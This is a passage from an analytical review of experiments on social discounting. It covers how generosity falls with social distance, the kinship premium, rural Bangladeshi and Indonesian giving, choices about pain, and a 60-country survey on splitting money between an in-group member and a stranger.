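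This rules out sharp drops from everything to nothing among the students whose answers the function could fit, but not other thresholds. For example, a student might give half to everyone up to number 20 and nothing to numbers 50 and 100. Because the function must start at 100 percent, the closest fit has a b of about 0.3, which is lower than the French average. That would suggest distance barely affects the student's giving, even though it stops after number 20. Equal splits are a natural choice in this task, so some of the low values of b could belong to people with a threshold.

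Liu and colleagues also treat 1/a as the border between close and distant relationships, and they place it between numbers 3 and 5 in both groups. Giving should have fallen to 37 percent at 1/a, but the average share in both groups did not fall to 36 percent until number 20. The standard deviation of a was more than twice its mean in each group, so a few students with very high values probably raised the mean and made the border appear closer.

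### German and Chinese students

An earlier study, *Charity Begins at Home* (Strombach, Jin and colleagues, 2013), found a different cultural pattern. It had 50 German and 55 Chinese students choose between €75 to €165 for themselves alone and €75 each for themselves and another person, or equivalent amounts in yuan. The Chinese students were less generous than the Germans to the person closest to them (number 1) and more generous to numbers 20, 50 and 100. In the later experiment, the Chinese students were more generous than the French to people close to them and did not differ from the French in their generosity to distant people.

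The tasks may explain some of this. In the German-Chinese experiment, sharing usually increased the total paid out, and Strombach and colleagues found that the Chinese students' choices came closer to maximizing the total. Someone who picks the larger total makes the same choice for a brother and a stranger, which looks like generosity to strangers. That motive can't affect how people divide a fixed sum, and the results of that task don't show the Chinese students' extra generosity to distant people.

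Strombach and colleagues fitted the same three functions to the median answers. The constant sensitivity function again fitted the Chinese students' answers best, with an AIC of −19.8 against −15.1 for the hyperbola, while the hyperbola fitted the Germans' answers slightly better. The researchers kept the hyperbola for both groups because they did not consider the constant sensitivity function a substantial improvement.

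The Chinese students in that experiment gave up about 78 percent of the maximum for both number 1 and number 2, and 67 percent for number 5. This looks like the plateau that a b above 1 would produce. But the Chinese students who divided money freely went from 84 percent for number 1 to 70 percent for number 2, so the two studies conflict on whether the average Chinese student has a plateau.

### The kinship premium

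More than 90 percent of the students in each country named a family member as number 1 on their list, and more than 40 percent still did so at number 5. A steep decline in giving over these positions could therefore reflect the change from relatives to friends. Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of family membership while holding distance constant, and found that family members received about 12 percentage points more of the sum than other people.

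Curry, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Altruism in social networks*, called this extra generosity the kinship premium. They asked 111 people how close they felt to 12 relatives and friends and how willing they would be to help each one. Participants were more willing to help relatives than emotional closeness predicted.

Rachlin and Jones (2008), in *Altruism Among Relatives and Non-Relatives*, had already found the same pattern in a social discounting task with hypothetical money. Undergraduates gave up significantly more for a relative than for a non-relative at the same social distance. Rachlin and Jones linked this to William Hamilton's theory of kin selection, which predicts more altruism between people who share more genes. The results with real money and named recipients make it less likely that people favor relatives only when the money is hypothetical.

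In the Chinese and French data, the premium for relatives shrank by roughly 0.8 percentage points with each place on the list. At that rate, a premium of 12 points would disappear after 15 places. The premium was about 10 points larger among the Chinese students over positions 1 to 20, and it shrank faster for them. The two groups did not differ in what they gave to non-relatives, so the difference between them came entirely from how they treated family.

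The kind of relative also changes along the list. Number 1 is often a mother, while a relative at number 20 may be a cousin. Of the 51 French students, 27 placed a relative at number 20, compared with 11 of the Chinese students. The fading premium may therefore reflect which relatives the students named near the end of the list.

Studies disagree on which relatives people favour beyond what emotional closeness explains. *Going That Extra Mile* (Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar, 2013) found that people travelled further to visit parents, children and siblings than to visit more distant kin, even after accounting for closeness. For distant kin, closeness explained the whole effect. Booysen and colleagues found nearly the reverse in South Africa. After they controlled for closeness, students gave up about R37 more for aunts, uncles, nieces, nephews and grandparents than for neighbours, acquaintances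 and strangers, when the recipient stood to gain R160. For parents and siblings, the extra R26 was not statistically significant, and giving depended heavily on how close the relationship was.

That study also found premiums of R45 for partners, about the same as the R42 for kin in general, and R14 for friends. Partners usually share no close ancestry with the chooser, so kin selection can't directly explain their premium. Liu and colleagues counted partners as family, so part of their kinship premium may be a premium for partners. In *Neural representations of the value of helping the family during adolescence*, adolescents gave most to family, less to friends and least to strangers. Giving to family and friends rose with age, while giving to strangers did not.

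The premium for relatives could still reflect a gradual decline in giving with social distance, rather than a threshold at the edge of the family. Booysen and colleagues built their closeness measure from a ten-point rating, the length of the relationship, how often the two people communicated, and whether they lived together. They call it an imperfect proxy. If relatives are closer in some way that the measure misses, such as a lifetime of favours owed, the analysis would attribute the effect of that closeness to kinship, even if giving depended on closeness alone.

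### Whether a line near the self implies a line far away

Taken at face value, the kinship premium shows that people consider categories as well as distance when they decide how much to give. This makes it more plausible that they also draw a line by category among more distant people, but it isn't evidence that they do, because a student who would give nothing to some despised group need not name any of its members.

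People outside the family line lose a bonus but still receive a substantial share, whereas people beyond an exclusion line receive nothing, however much they would gain. The premiums for partners, relatives and friends could fall to zero at some point, or they could keep shrinking in small steps. The family line is also not especially rigid, since the bonus for being family shrinks with distance.

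The French students may have drawn a line further out, between people they know and people they don't. A hyperbola fitted to the average shares for the six named positions predicts about 20 percent at number 50 and 12 percent at number 100. An exponential predicts about 14 percent and 3 percent. The students gave 11 percent and 8 percent, so giving fell further by number 50 than either curve predicts and then almost levelled off, as it would with such a line. The Chinese shares at these positions are close to a hyperbola's predictions.

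But the recipient changed at the same point, from a person the student had named to a charity. Students may give less to a charity because they doubt it or because nobody will thank them. The position the charity stood for also mattered, since the Chinese students gave the same project more than twice as much under the label 50 as under the label 100.

The average share given to number 100 was nearly the same in the two countries, at 0.07 among the Chinese students and 0.08 among the French. The French shares varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.15 compared with 0.08 among the Chinese. Because shares can't go below zero, the French figures imply that many students gave little or nothing and a few gave a lot. Some of those who gave nothing may have put no weight on strangers, but people who put a small positive weight on them might also keep everything when giving one euro costs one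 euro.

A refusal is more telling when it saves the chooser nothing. On the last line of each list that Booysen and colleagues used, a student chose between R0 for themselves and R160 for the other person. On 22 of the 791 lists, the student took the selfish option on every line, including this one. Sixteen of those 22 lists were for the people numbered 50 and 100, which is about 7 percent of all lists for these two positions, against about 1 percent for the five closer ones. Booysen and colleagues suggest envy, spite or a misunderstanding of the task. Misunderstanding alone would not obviously be more common for distant people, though a student who can't picture number 100 may answer carelessly.

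Strombach and colleagues excluded from their analysis four students, three Chinese and one German, who always chose selfishly, even when sharing would have cost them nothing. This is reasonable for comparing the slopes of two groups, but it removes the people whose choices look most like placing zero weight on others.

The whole comparison has other limits. Each group had only about 50 students, so even a fairly common pattern of exclusion would involve only a handful of people. A yuan was worth less than 15 euro cents when the students took part, so the Chinese students were dividing much smaller sums, and people tend to be more generous with small sums. None of these studies asked about anyone between numbers 20 and 50, the range where the students stopped naming people and the French shares fell most sharply.

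## Giving in rural Bangladesh and Indonesia, and choices about pain

Nearly all the curves so far describe Americans, university students or both. In *Generalizability is not optional*, Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019) reviewed 21 publications that used something close to the standard list task, and 40 of the 43 participant groups fitted that description. The researchers then gave the task to 200 people in four villages in northwestern Bangladesh and 44 people in a rural settlement in West Sumatra, Indonesia. Forty American undergraduates did a nearly identical version.

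### A list the villagers could not use

The usual instructions didn't work in Bangladesh, so Daniel Hruschka of Arizona State University, one of the researchers, spent four field seasons there with his team redesigning them before the experiment could start. According to ASU News' *Social scientists’ methods don’t always translate well between cultures* (2018), asking villagers to imagine a list of 100 people only confused them. Overlapping circles, overlapping stick figures and a row of baskets running from left to right also failed to convey closeness. The villagers understood the idea when the baskets were set out in a line leading away from them, and they then used photographs of adults from the village to show how close they were to each one.

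These failures matter because if participants can't read the scale, their answers will have nothing to do with distance as the experimenter defines it. The average gift to number 1 will then match the average gift to number 20, and participants will seem to care equally about everyone. Liu and colleagues marked each position on a left-to-right row of icons, which students could follow but these villagers probably could not.

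The team also gave the redesigned task to American students who had done the original version, and it showed the same strong link between closeness and generosity. The new task can therefore detect a decline in generosity with social distance where there is one. The student results don't show whether the villagers understood the task in the same way, but the checks described below give some evidence on this.

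### Distance and need

Each participant listed the 20 people they felt closest to outside their own household, ranked them by closeness, and made six choices about each of the people ranked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. In Bangladesh, each choice was between giving that person 5 kilograms of rice and keeping 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0.5 kilograms. The Indonesians and Americans chose between amounts of money, up to 50,000 rupiah and $25 respectively. In each place, the largest amount was worth between half a day's and a full day's wages.

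The participant chose between two options, each printed on a paper ticket. Behind a screen, the participant dropped the preferred ticket into a bucket marked "lottery" and the other into one marked "trash". The experimenter later drew one lottery ticket and paid it out, without telling the recipient who had sent the gift.

Many participants outside the United States had no single crossover point, so the researchers used a score. They added up the amounts a participant gave up for someone and divided by the most the participant could have given up. For rice, the maximum is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 15.5 kilograms. A participant willing to give up up to 2 kilograms, but no more, scores 3.5 ÷ 15.5, or about 0.23, which implies a concern weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

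The researchers then estimated how the score changed with the natural logarithm of social distance, holding constant the recipient's genetic relatedness and need. Participants had rated each recipient as needier than themselves, equally needy or less needy.

| | American students | Bangladeshi villagers | Indonesian villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 200 | 44 |
| Slope on log distance | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
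| Slope with no controls for need or relatedness | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Change in score if the recipient is less needy rather than needier | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| Gave nothing to any of the five people | 1 | 165 | 2 |
| Givers who switched back and forth | 9 of 39 | 28 of 35 | 42 of 42 |

The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so a slope of −0.10 lowers the score by 0.30 between number 1 and number 20. For an unrelated person needier than the student, the score falls from 0.71 to 0.41. Among the Indonesians, the difference between needier and less needy recipients was just as large, but the score changed by only about 0.02 from the top of the list to the bottom.

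The Indonesian result depends on whether the analysis controls for need. Tiokhin's doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Reliability and Generalizability of Scientific Research* (2018), reports an Indonesian slope of −0.04 without controls, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to −0.02. So the Indonesians did give less to people further down the list, though their giving fell only about a third as steeply as the Americans'. Controlling for need nearly eliminates the slope, and Tiokhin and colleagues conclude that need was responsible for it.

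The usual experiments do not measure need, so −0.04 is the fairer figure to compare with their results. Participants also rated need after making their choices, and giving money to a close friend may have made them see that friend as needier.

On average, the Bangladeshi answers did not vary with social distance. According to Tiokhin's approximate Bayes factors, they were 9 to 20 times more probable if distance had no average effect than if it had some.

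Participants also made the same choices for a stranger, which could show whether giving drops beyond the people they know. When the recipient was unrelated to the participant and needier, the Americans' estimated score was 0.75 for number 1, 0.45 for number 20 and 0.39 for the stranger. The Indonesians scored 0.63 for number 1 and 0.60 for the stranger, and the Bangladeshis scored 0.09 and 0.08. No group treated the stranger very differently from the last person on their list.

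At the end, the researchers asked participants to explain their choices. Most people in all three places mentioned need. Most Americans also mentioned the relationship, but only 45 percent of Indonesians and 15 percent of Bangladeshis did, and nearly all of those Indonesians talked about helping family.

### Nothing for anyone

Of the 200 Bangladeshis, 160 gave nothing to anyone. According to Tiokhin's dissertation, 165 gave nothing to the five people on their own list. The villagers also made choices for an unknown person and an acquaintance in the village, so five of them seem to have given only to one or both of these.

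The average Bangladeshi score of about 0.04 represents hardly anybody, because 165 people scored zero and the other 35 averaged roughly 0.2. A score of 0.2 is close to that of someone who will give up 2 kilograms so that another person gets 5. Fitting a single smooth curve to these answers would assign every villager a tiny concern weight. A two-stage model suits the answers better because it can estimate first whether a villager gives at all and then how much.

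But the first stage in this model separates people who give from people who don't, whereas someone who excludes a group gives to some people and never to others. The 165 refused the person they felt closest to outside their household as firmly as they refused number 20, so their answers don't show a cutoff between people who count and people who don't.

Villagers who kept the rice in the experiment probably still care about their closest friends. An earlier study in the same part of Bangladesh found that social distance was strongly related to how much people reported helping one another. A villager who helps a close friend through the year but keeps the rice in an experiment must have some reason other than indifference.

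As in the Tsimane interviews, someone who refuses even the cheapest gift could still give the recipient any weight below 0.1. A weight that low is enough to explain refusals to give to distant acquaintances, but it would be surprising for one's closest friend.

A local norm may explain more. In informal interviews, villagers told the researchers that people frown on giving to someone who is not in need, because it signals superiority. Suppose that breaking the norm feels as bad as losing s kilograms of rice. A villager with weight α then gives up c kilograms for the other person's 5 only if

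5α > c + s

With no norm, a villager with a weight of 0.8 would give at most 4 kilograms. If s is 4, that villager would refuse all six offers, because even the one requiring the smallest sacrifice would need a weight above 0.9. The choices were anonymous, so the norm would have to act through the villager's own conscience, or through a suspicion that the recipient would guess.

The norm also fits the pattern of giving. The estimated Bangladeshi score was about 0.02 for a recipient less needy than the villager and 0.15 for a needier one. Indonesians have nearly the opposite norm. They expect anyone with a windfall to share it, especially with the needy, and shame those who don't. The Bangladeshi norm could keep gifts near zero for almost everyone, and the Indonesian norm could keep them high. In both cases, personal closeness would have less effect on giving.

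The list also left out the participant's own household. Rice that a villager keeps probably feeds a spouse, children or parents, who may be the people the villager cares about most. An American undergraduate who keeps $25 is more likely to spend it on herself, and if she has moved out, her parents can be on her list. Keeping the rice in Bangladesh may therefore have been much less selfish than keeping the money in the United States.

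### What the checks rule out

Tiokhin and colleagues anticipated the objection that the Bangladeshis gave too little for any slope to show. They reply that half a kilogram was a very small sacrifice, which left plenty of room for variation above it. But this doesn't address the 165 people who never gave up more than that, because the study could not detect a slope among weights below 0.1. The Indonesian comparison is more persuasive, because the Indonesians gave generously and still showed little or no slope.

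The 35 Bangladeshi givers provide a better check. Their slope was 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.04, so they did not discount nearly as steeply as the Americans, whose slope was −0.10. If the 35 had matched the American slope and everyone else had stayed at zero, the average slope across all 200 Bangladeshis would have been about −0.018, almost exactly the smallest slope that the researchers calculated they had a 95 percent chance of detecting. In Indonesia the smallest such slope was −0.040, the same size as the decline before controls, so the study could have missed a modest decline there.

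It is harder to tell whether participants understood the choices. Most Bangladeshi givers and every Indonesian giver switched back and forth at least once, which researchers usually read as confusion. But they gave more to needier people, and gave more often when they had to give up less to do so, so they were not choosing at random. Some Bangladeshis who thought aloud in pilot sessions were keeping a running total of what they had given up. One refused to give up 3 kilograms because they had already given up 5 and 2 in earlier choices. Switching back and forth makes sense for someone who treats the choices as parts of one gift.

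The Indonesian results also undermine the price test. A crossover point reveals a concern weight only if the participant judges each offer separately. The Americans' odds of sharing were 88 times higher at the lowest cost than at the highest, but the Indonesians' odds were only 3.5 times higher. An Indonesian who shares about as readily at one price as at another has no clear concern weight to measure. The researchers found no difference in how distance affected consistent and inconsistent givers, but Bangladesh had only seven consistent givers and Indonesia had none.

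The ranking seems to have worked. In all three places, people further down the list were less closely related to the participant, and participants felt less close to them on a separate measure. Wen, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research*, use the Bangladeshi work as an example of a Western measure that did not capture local ideas of closeness. That criticism fits the original list of 100 better than the redesigned task, in which villagers ranked real people using the local word *ghonishto* (literally "thick").

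The researchers say they can only speculate about whether the flat line comes from resource scarcity, norms about gifts, or something about the lottery. Others have continued to treat the decline as universal. For example, *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (2023) describes it as robust across settings and cultures.

### Herders who gave little to everyone

*Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* (Boyer, Lienard and Xu, 2012) compared city dwellers in Yueyang, in China's Hunan province, with students in St. Louis and with the Turkana, nomadic herders in Kenya who live under constant threat of drought and raids. Participants chose between options such as $100 for themselves and $200 for someone else. The study identified the other person by a relationship that made sense locally, such as sibling, best friend or high-school friend, instead of by rank.

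The Turkana shared much less than the Chinese and the Americans, whatever the relationship, and those two groups did not differ significantly from each other. The Turkana still gave less as social distance increased, whereas the Bangladeshis gave about the same small amount at every distance.

The categories differed between sites, which makes it hard to compare how steeply giving fell, so Tiokhin and colleagues left the study out of their review. The difference in overall giving is more informative, particularly alongside a questionnaire from the same project. The Turkana rated their chances of getting help from people such as neighbours and extended kin, if they needed it, about as high as the Chinese and the Americans did. So people who share little in an experiment may live among neighbours who can count on one another.

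### Choosing who gets the pain

Norms may also make people seem more concerned for others than their choices about money suggest. In *Social discounting of pain*, Story, Kurth‐Nelson and colleagues (2020) asked 67 people online to imagine a treatment that would protect them from dementia but required an injection into the bone marrow, which would hurt for half an hour. Either the participant or a donor could receive the injection. The donor was number 1, 5, 14, 45 or 97 on the participant's list of 100 people.

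Pain intensity ranged from 1 to 9 on a ten-point scale. A participant might have to choose between a pain of 7 for themselves and a pain of 5 for the donor. The choices were symmetrical, so someone who cared equally about both people would assign the pain to the donor about half the time. Participants did so in 40 percent of choices for the person closest to them, 50 percent for number 5 and 57 percent for number 45. They therefore accepted a worse pain to spare their closest person a milder one, treated number 5 like themselves and favoured themselves only slightly over number 45.

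The amount of money people give falls much further over the same range. It drops by about two-thirds between numbers 1 and 45 on the 2006 curve, and by about four-fifths between numbers 1 and 50 among the students who divided real money in Liu and colleagues' study.

One can put the two goods on the same scale. Story and colleagues used nine pairs of intensities, with either the participant's pain or the donor's fixed at 5. If pain counts in proportion to its rating, someone with weight α assigns the pain to the donor whenever

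α < own pain ÷ donor's pain

The next table shows how often a perfectly consistent person would assign the pain to the donor, given each concern weight from the 2006 money curve.

| Position on the list | Weight from the money curve | Predicted share of choices giving the donor the pain | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

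The money weights come close to predicting the choices about pain for the first two positions, but they fail badly for number 45. The share of 0.57 there suggests a weight between about 0.7 and 1, at least twice the weight for money. Careless answers would pull the share towards one half, but only two participants seemed to be answering at random, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

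The comparison is still rough, because it is between different people and the pain was hypothetical. Story and colleagues say that studies comparing pain and money directly have found people more generous about pain, but they knew of none that had made this comparison across social distance.

Here too, the average hides differences between participants. Some hardly discounted at all, and others followed a hyperbola. Still others showed a step, accepting extra pain for their closest person and treating everyone else on the list about the same as themselves. The smooth model that Story and colleagues fitted described these answers less well. The step is a real category line in individual choices, but it separates only the closest person from everyone else, and concern continues beyond it. Three of the 67 always took the pain themselves, even when that meant taking a pain of 5 to spare the 97th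 person a pain of 1.

In the second part of the experiment, participants chose when a painful treatment should happen, either to themselves or to number 50. Most people prefer to get pain over with, even if it hurts more. The participants preferred this equally strongly for number 50 and for themselves. They gave up nothing by making these choices, so selfishness would not have made the two sets of answers differ.

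### One weight per person

The equation in the first section uses one concern weight per person for everything they gain or lose. To fit these results, number 45 would need a weight of about a third for money and close to 1 for pain, and a Bangladeshi villager's closest friend would need a weight below 0.1 for rice.

One way to keep a single weight is to add the cost of breaking a norm. Suppose that b is the other person's gain and s is what it costs the chooser to give an unwelcome or presumptuous gift. The chooser then switches at a price that makes the weight appear to be

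measured weight = α − s ÷ b

In the pain task, the norm works the other way. If hurting someone for one's own benefit carries a cost g, in points on the pain scale, the weight appears to be

measured weight = α + g ÷ other person's pain

With a true weight of 0.33 and a donor's pain of 5, a g of 3 raises the measured weight to 0.93. The same person could therefore look nearly indifferent to number 45 when choosing about money and nearly impartial when choosing about pain. Story and colleagues mention guilt about causing pain as one possible explanation for such choices, but their experiment does not test it. Their experiment, like Stegall and colleagues' loss task, involves making another person worse off.

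The other possibility is that people really do give different weights to different goods. Someone might want a distant acquaintance not to suffer but have no wish for that acquaintance to have more money. The two explanations lead to different predictions about larger gifts. If a norm attaches a fixed penalty to giving, the penalty should matter less as the stakes rise, so the measured weight for a gift should rise with its size. Rachlin and Jones found instead that weights for hypothetical money shrank as the sums grew. A fixed penalty therefore can't explain how their participants treated money, although it might still explain the refusals in Bangladesh, where the researchers offered only one size of gift.

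Either way, refusing to give someone money or rice is weak evidence that they count for nothing. Willingness to hurt them would be better evidence. The most revealing of the nine pairs in the pain task is a pain of 1 for oneself against a pain of 5 for the other person. Anyone who chooses the other person's pain must give it less than 0.2 of the weight they give their own, even if they feel no guilt about causing it. Story and colleagues' list of people ended, as usual, at an acquaintance, and they did not offer anyone this choice about a person outside the list.

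## Splitting money between one's own group and a stranger in 60 countries

A person who can keep the money may refuse to give it out of need or greed as easily as out of indifference to the recipient. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to divide money between two others and keep none. In *Universalism* (2025), Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden gave this choice to about 64,000 people in 60 countries, which together hold 85 percent of the world's population. In one question, a recipient could live anywhere in the world, so the answers cover people far more distant than anyone's 100 closest.

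### Two recipients and nothing for oneself

The Global Universalism Survey was part of Gallup's 2020 World Poll. Interviewers spoke to nationally representative samples, by telephone everywhere except India and Pakistan. They asked each respondent to imagine having earned $1,000, or a sum in local currency scaled to the country's income, and having to split all of it between two people with the same standard of living.

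One recipient was a random stranger from the respondent's country. The other was from one of the respondent's groups (the "in-group"): a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion or someone of the same ethnic background. Each respondent answered two of these five versions, chosen at random, and then divided $1,000 between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world.

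Cappelen and colleagues call a person universalist if they split the money equally every time. They took the idea and most of the method from *Moral Universalism* (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, 2019; journal version 2022). In that study, 6,591 Americans made 16 splits of $100 between a random person and a member of groups such as their extended family, their colleagues or people who shared their hobbies. Enke and colleagues describe altruism as a line plotted against social distance, which falls steeply for some people and stays flat for others. Universalists are the people whose line is flat, whether their altruism is high or low.

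A universalist therefore need not be generous. Someone who gives everybody a weight of 0.02 should split the money equally, just like someone who gives everybody a weight of 1. Even a person who cares about neither recipient has to allocate the money, and an equal split is an easy choice.

To check whether hypothetical money was a fair substitute for real money, Enke and colleagues had 300 people make some of the splits twice, a week apart, once with each. Their answers correlated at .38. Among 100 people who had real money at stake both times, the correlation was .33. Hypothetical answers therefore predicted paid ones about as well as paid answers predicted each other. Neither correlation is high, so one person's answers on a single day are a noisy guide to their weights.

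### Average splits by relationship and country

With the plain wording, respondents gave the in-group member 63.4 percent of the money on average. They gave more to relatives, friends and neighbours than to people who only shared their religion or ethnicity, and a relative received about 22 percent more than someone of the same religion. Relatives received the most in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends received the second most in 42.

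Nationality also affected how people split the money. Averaged across countries, respondents gave 37.5 percent to a person from anywhere in the world when the other recipient was a compatriot, close to the 38.1 percent they gave a compatriot stranger when the other recipient was a member of one of their own groups. Most respondents would know a random compatriot no better than a random foreigner, so acquaintance can't explain the preference for compatriots. The Tsimane interviews showed a similar drop between a stranger from the same ethnic group and one from another, but with only 18 people.

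Across all the questions, the more distant person received about 26 percent of the money in China, India and Israel and 46 percent in Ethiopia. Country accounts for only 8.4 percent of the variation between individuals. Some of the rest is noise, and some is real disagreement within countries. People in richer countries gave the more distant person, if anything, a slightly smaller share. People in countries with a history of tight extended families gave strangers less, which fits the theory that people learn to favour kin where they depend on kin for their livelihood, though a correlation across countries can't establish the cause.

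The split measures only a ratio of weights, so a respondent who gives most of the money to a relative may have an unusually high weight for relatives or an unusually low one for strangers. In the 60-country survey, Chinese respondents gave the more distant person less than French respondents did. An experiment that Liu and colleagues ran with students in Guangzhou and Lyon suggests that this may reflect a higher weight for relatives rather than coldness to strangers, because the Chinese students gave relatives more than the French students did and treated strangers about the same.

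Indonesia and Bangladesh were among the 20 countries where the more distant person received least, even though the villagers whom Tiokhin and colleagues studied there hardly varied their gifts with closeness. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Survey respondents were told to assume equal living standards, which removed the differences in need that had guided the villagers. They also had to give the whole sum away, so a norm against presumptuous gifts couldn't keep the amounts near zero. Finally, the survey's "person in your family" could be a spouse or a child, while the villagers' list left out their own households.

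### Asking for the morally right split

Interviewers instead asked a random half of the respondents how much they would give if they did what they thought was morally right. This lowered the average share for the in-group member by only 0.6 percentage points. Also telling some of them that both recipients were equally good people made no statistically significant difference.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that most people who favour their own group think it right to do so. Singer's students saw no moral difference between a near child and a distant one. The two views need not conflict, because a person could accept a duty to rescue any dying child and still think that a windfall should go mainly to a brother.

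The moral wording may also have made little difference because no real money was at stake. People who heard the plain question may already have been describing the split they approve of. If so, we can infer little from the small gap about whether the same people would favour their relatives more than they think right when the money is real.

Who hands out the money may matter more. Athias and Ventelou (2025), in *Universalism Across Private and Collective Allocation Channels*, asked a representative sample of about 1,000 people in France to split €40 between a French person and a stranger, both living in France. They then asked how the French state should split the same sum, and how it should split €40 of healthcare. Respondents gave the stranger up to 10 percent less when the state was paying. Their own splits and the ones they chose for the state correlated at .76, so most people ranked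 roughly the same in generosity to the stranger, but a weight estimated from one kind of question would not quite fit the other.

### What the averages hide

Half of the decisions in the 60-country survey were equal splits, and in 15 percent the in-group member got everything. The in-group member's average share was 63.4 percent, so the remaining 35 percent of decisions must have given them about 67 percent on average. Fairly few people therefore chose the average split.

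Averages can vary smoothly even if every answer sits at one of the two popular points. Imagine a population in which everyone either splits equally or gives the in-group member everything. Then

average in-group share = 50% + 50% × (share of people who give everything)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 14 percent of people give everything to someone of their own religion rather than a stranger, 24 percent do so for a neighbour and 40 percent for a relative, while everyone else splits the money evenly. The averages would be 57, 62 and 70 percent, which look like a gentle slope from family outwards. Differences between countries could look just as gradual. An Ethiopian average of 54 percent for the in-group would require 8 percent of people to give everything, and a Chinese average of 74 percent would require 48 percent. Averaging could hide individual cut-offs in the list task in the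 same way, but here the all-or-nothing answers are visible because the researchers reported the distribution as well as the mean.

The real respondents' answers were more mixed than those of this imaginary population. Between a quarter and a third of decisions fell between an equal split and everything, so many people gave graded answers. Still, Enke and colleagues' smooth line describes the population as a whole better than it describes most individuals.

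About 26 percent of respondents split equally in every question. Nearly everyone answered three questions, so these people gave about 26 percent of all answers. Equal splits made up 50 percent of answers, and the other 24 points came from the remaining 74 percent of people, who split equally about a third of the time. Someone in this second group might treat a stranger exactly like a person of their own religion but strongly favor a friend over the stranger. That looks like a line between categories, though it doesn't exclude the stranger entirely.

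An equal split can also be the answer that takes the least thought. If Gallup's respondents chose it more often because the money was imaginary, as people did in the dictator games that Brañas-Garza and colleagues ran, the survey overstates how many people give strangers and friends equal weight.

### Whether giving a stranger nothing shows a weight of zero

Respondents who gave the stranger nothing are the most likely to exclude strangers from moral concern. About 17 percent of people gave the more distant person at most a fifth of the money across their answers, and 6 percent gave everything to the in-group member every time. Economists call an all-or-nothing split a corner allocation.

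A zero weight would produce a corner allocation, but a substantial positive weight can too, depending on how quickly extra money loses value. Economists often model the value of one more dollar to someone who has received x dollars as x^(−ρ), where a higher ρ means that extra money loses value faster. Doubling what someone has received halves the value of their next dollar at ρ = 1, but lowers it by only about 7 percent at ρ = 0.1.

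A respondent who follows the concern-weight equation keeps moving dollars until the last one does equal good, by their own weights, in either place:

α_G × (in-group amount)^(−ρ) = α_S × (stranger's amount)^(−ρ)

Here α_G is the weight for the in-group member and α_S the weight for the stranger. Rearranging gives

in-group amount ÷ stranger's amount = (α_G ÷ α_S)^(1/ρ)

With weights of 1 and 0.8, the ratio is 1.25 when ρ = 1, and the in-group member gets 56 percent. When ρ = 0.1, the ratio is 1.25^10, or about 9.3, and the in-group member gets about 90 percent. As ρ approaches zero, the share going to whoever has the higher weight approaches 100 percent, however small the difference in weights. The next table shows the in-group member's share for several weights, with α_G fixed at 1.

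| Stranger's weight | ρ = 2 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 53% | 56% | 61% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 91% | 99% | Practically 100% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 99% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A zero weight gives the stranger nothing at any positive ρ. In the other rows the stranger should get something, though it may be less than a dollar. But people tend to answer in round numbers. If respondents round to the nearest $100, any amount below $50 becomes zero. This happens when the stranger's weight is below about 0.05 at ρ = 1, or below about 0.75 at ρ = 0.1.

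Cappelen and colleagues assume ρ = 1, which lets them infer the weights directly from the split. An in-group share of 80 percent then means that the stranger counts a quarter as much as an in-group member. The same split would imply a weight of one half at ρ = 0.5 and one sixteenth at ρ = 2. The ranking of respondents by universalism doesn't depend on the value of ρ as long as they all have the same one. If ρ varies, some of the people who look most parochial may think that the second $500 is worth nearly as much to someone as the first.

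The assumption also treats the $1,000 as all that each recipient has. Suppose a respondent thinks of each recipient as having an income of $20,000 and values total income by its logarithm. The in-group member's last dollar is then worth nearly as much as the first, because $1,000 is a small addition to $20,000. This respondent will give the stranger nothing if the stranger's weight is below 20,000 ÷ 21,000, or about 0.95, and will split the money 60 to 40 only if the weight is about 0.99. It is unlikely that all the people who gave graded answers had weights between 0.95 and 1, so most respondents probably considered only how to divide the $1,000. But anyone who did think about total income could have given the stranger nothing while caring about both recipients almost equally.

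### Comparing the same person's answers

All three questions that a respondent answered included a stranger from the respondent's own country. A respondent who puts no weight on that stranger should give them nothing, whether the other person is a relative or a neighbour, provided the respondent cares about both. Someone who gives a relative everything but a neighbour only 60 percent must therefore put some weight on the stranger.

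Mixed answers of some kind were common in the survey. The 6 percent of people who always gave the in-group member everything account for about 6 of the 15 percentage points of corner allocations. The other 9 points came from people who gave the more distant person something in at least one other question. Cappelen and colleagues do not report how many of these people gave different answers about the same stranger, so the totals only hint at how often a corner allocation goes with a positive weight.

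Zero weights don't easily explain even the 6 percent, who gave a compatriot nothing when the other recipient was, say, a friend, but everything when the other recipient could be from anywhere in the world. If the compatriot's weight were zero, they would have had no reason to favour that person over the foreigner. Smoothly falling weights, such as 1 for the friend, 0.8 for the compatriot and 0.6 for the foreigner, would produce all of these answers if ρ were about 0.05. A rule of always putting the nearer person first would also produce them, and a respondent who followed it might still be willing to help a stranger when nobody nearer stood to lose.

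That argument doesn't apply to the foreigner, who appeared in only one question. A respondent who gave the foreigner nothing might place no weight on foreigners, place slightly less weight on them than on compatriots, or follow a rule of putting compatriots first. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities, and the foreigner is the recipient people seem most likely to exclude.

Changing the price of giving would help distinguish a positive weight for the stranger from a zero weight. In every question, a dollar withheld from one recipient went to the other. If each dollar sent to the stranger became $1.50, a respondent with a weight of 1 for the in-group member, a weight of 0.8 for the stranger and a ρ of 0.1 would go from giving the in-group member 90 percent of the money to giving them about 20 percent, while a respondent with a zero weight for the stranger would not change their split.

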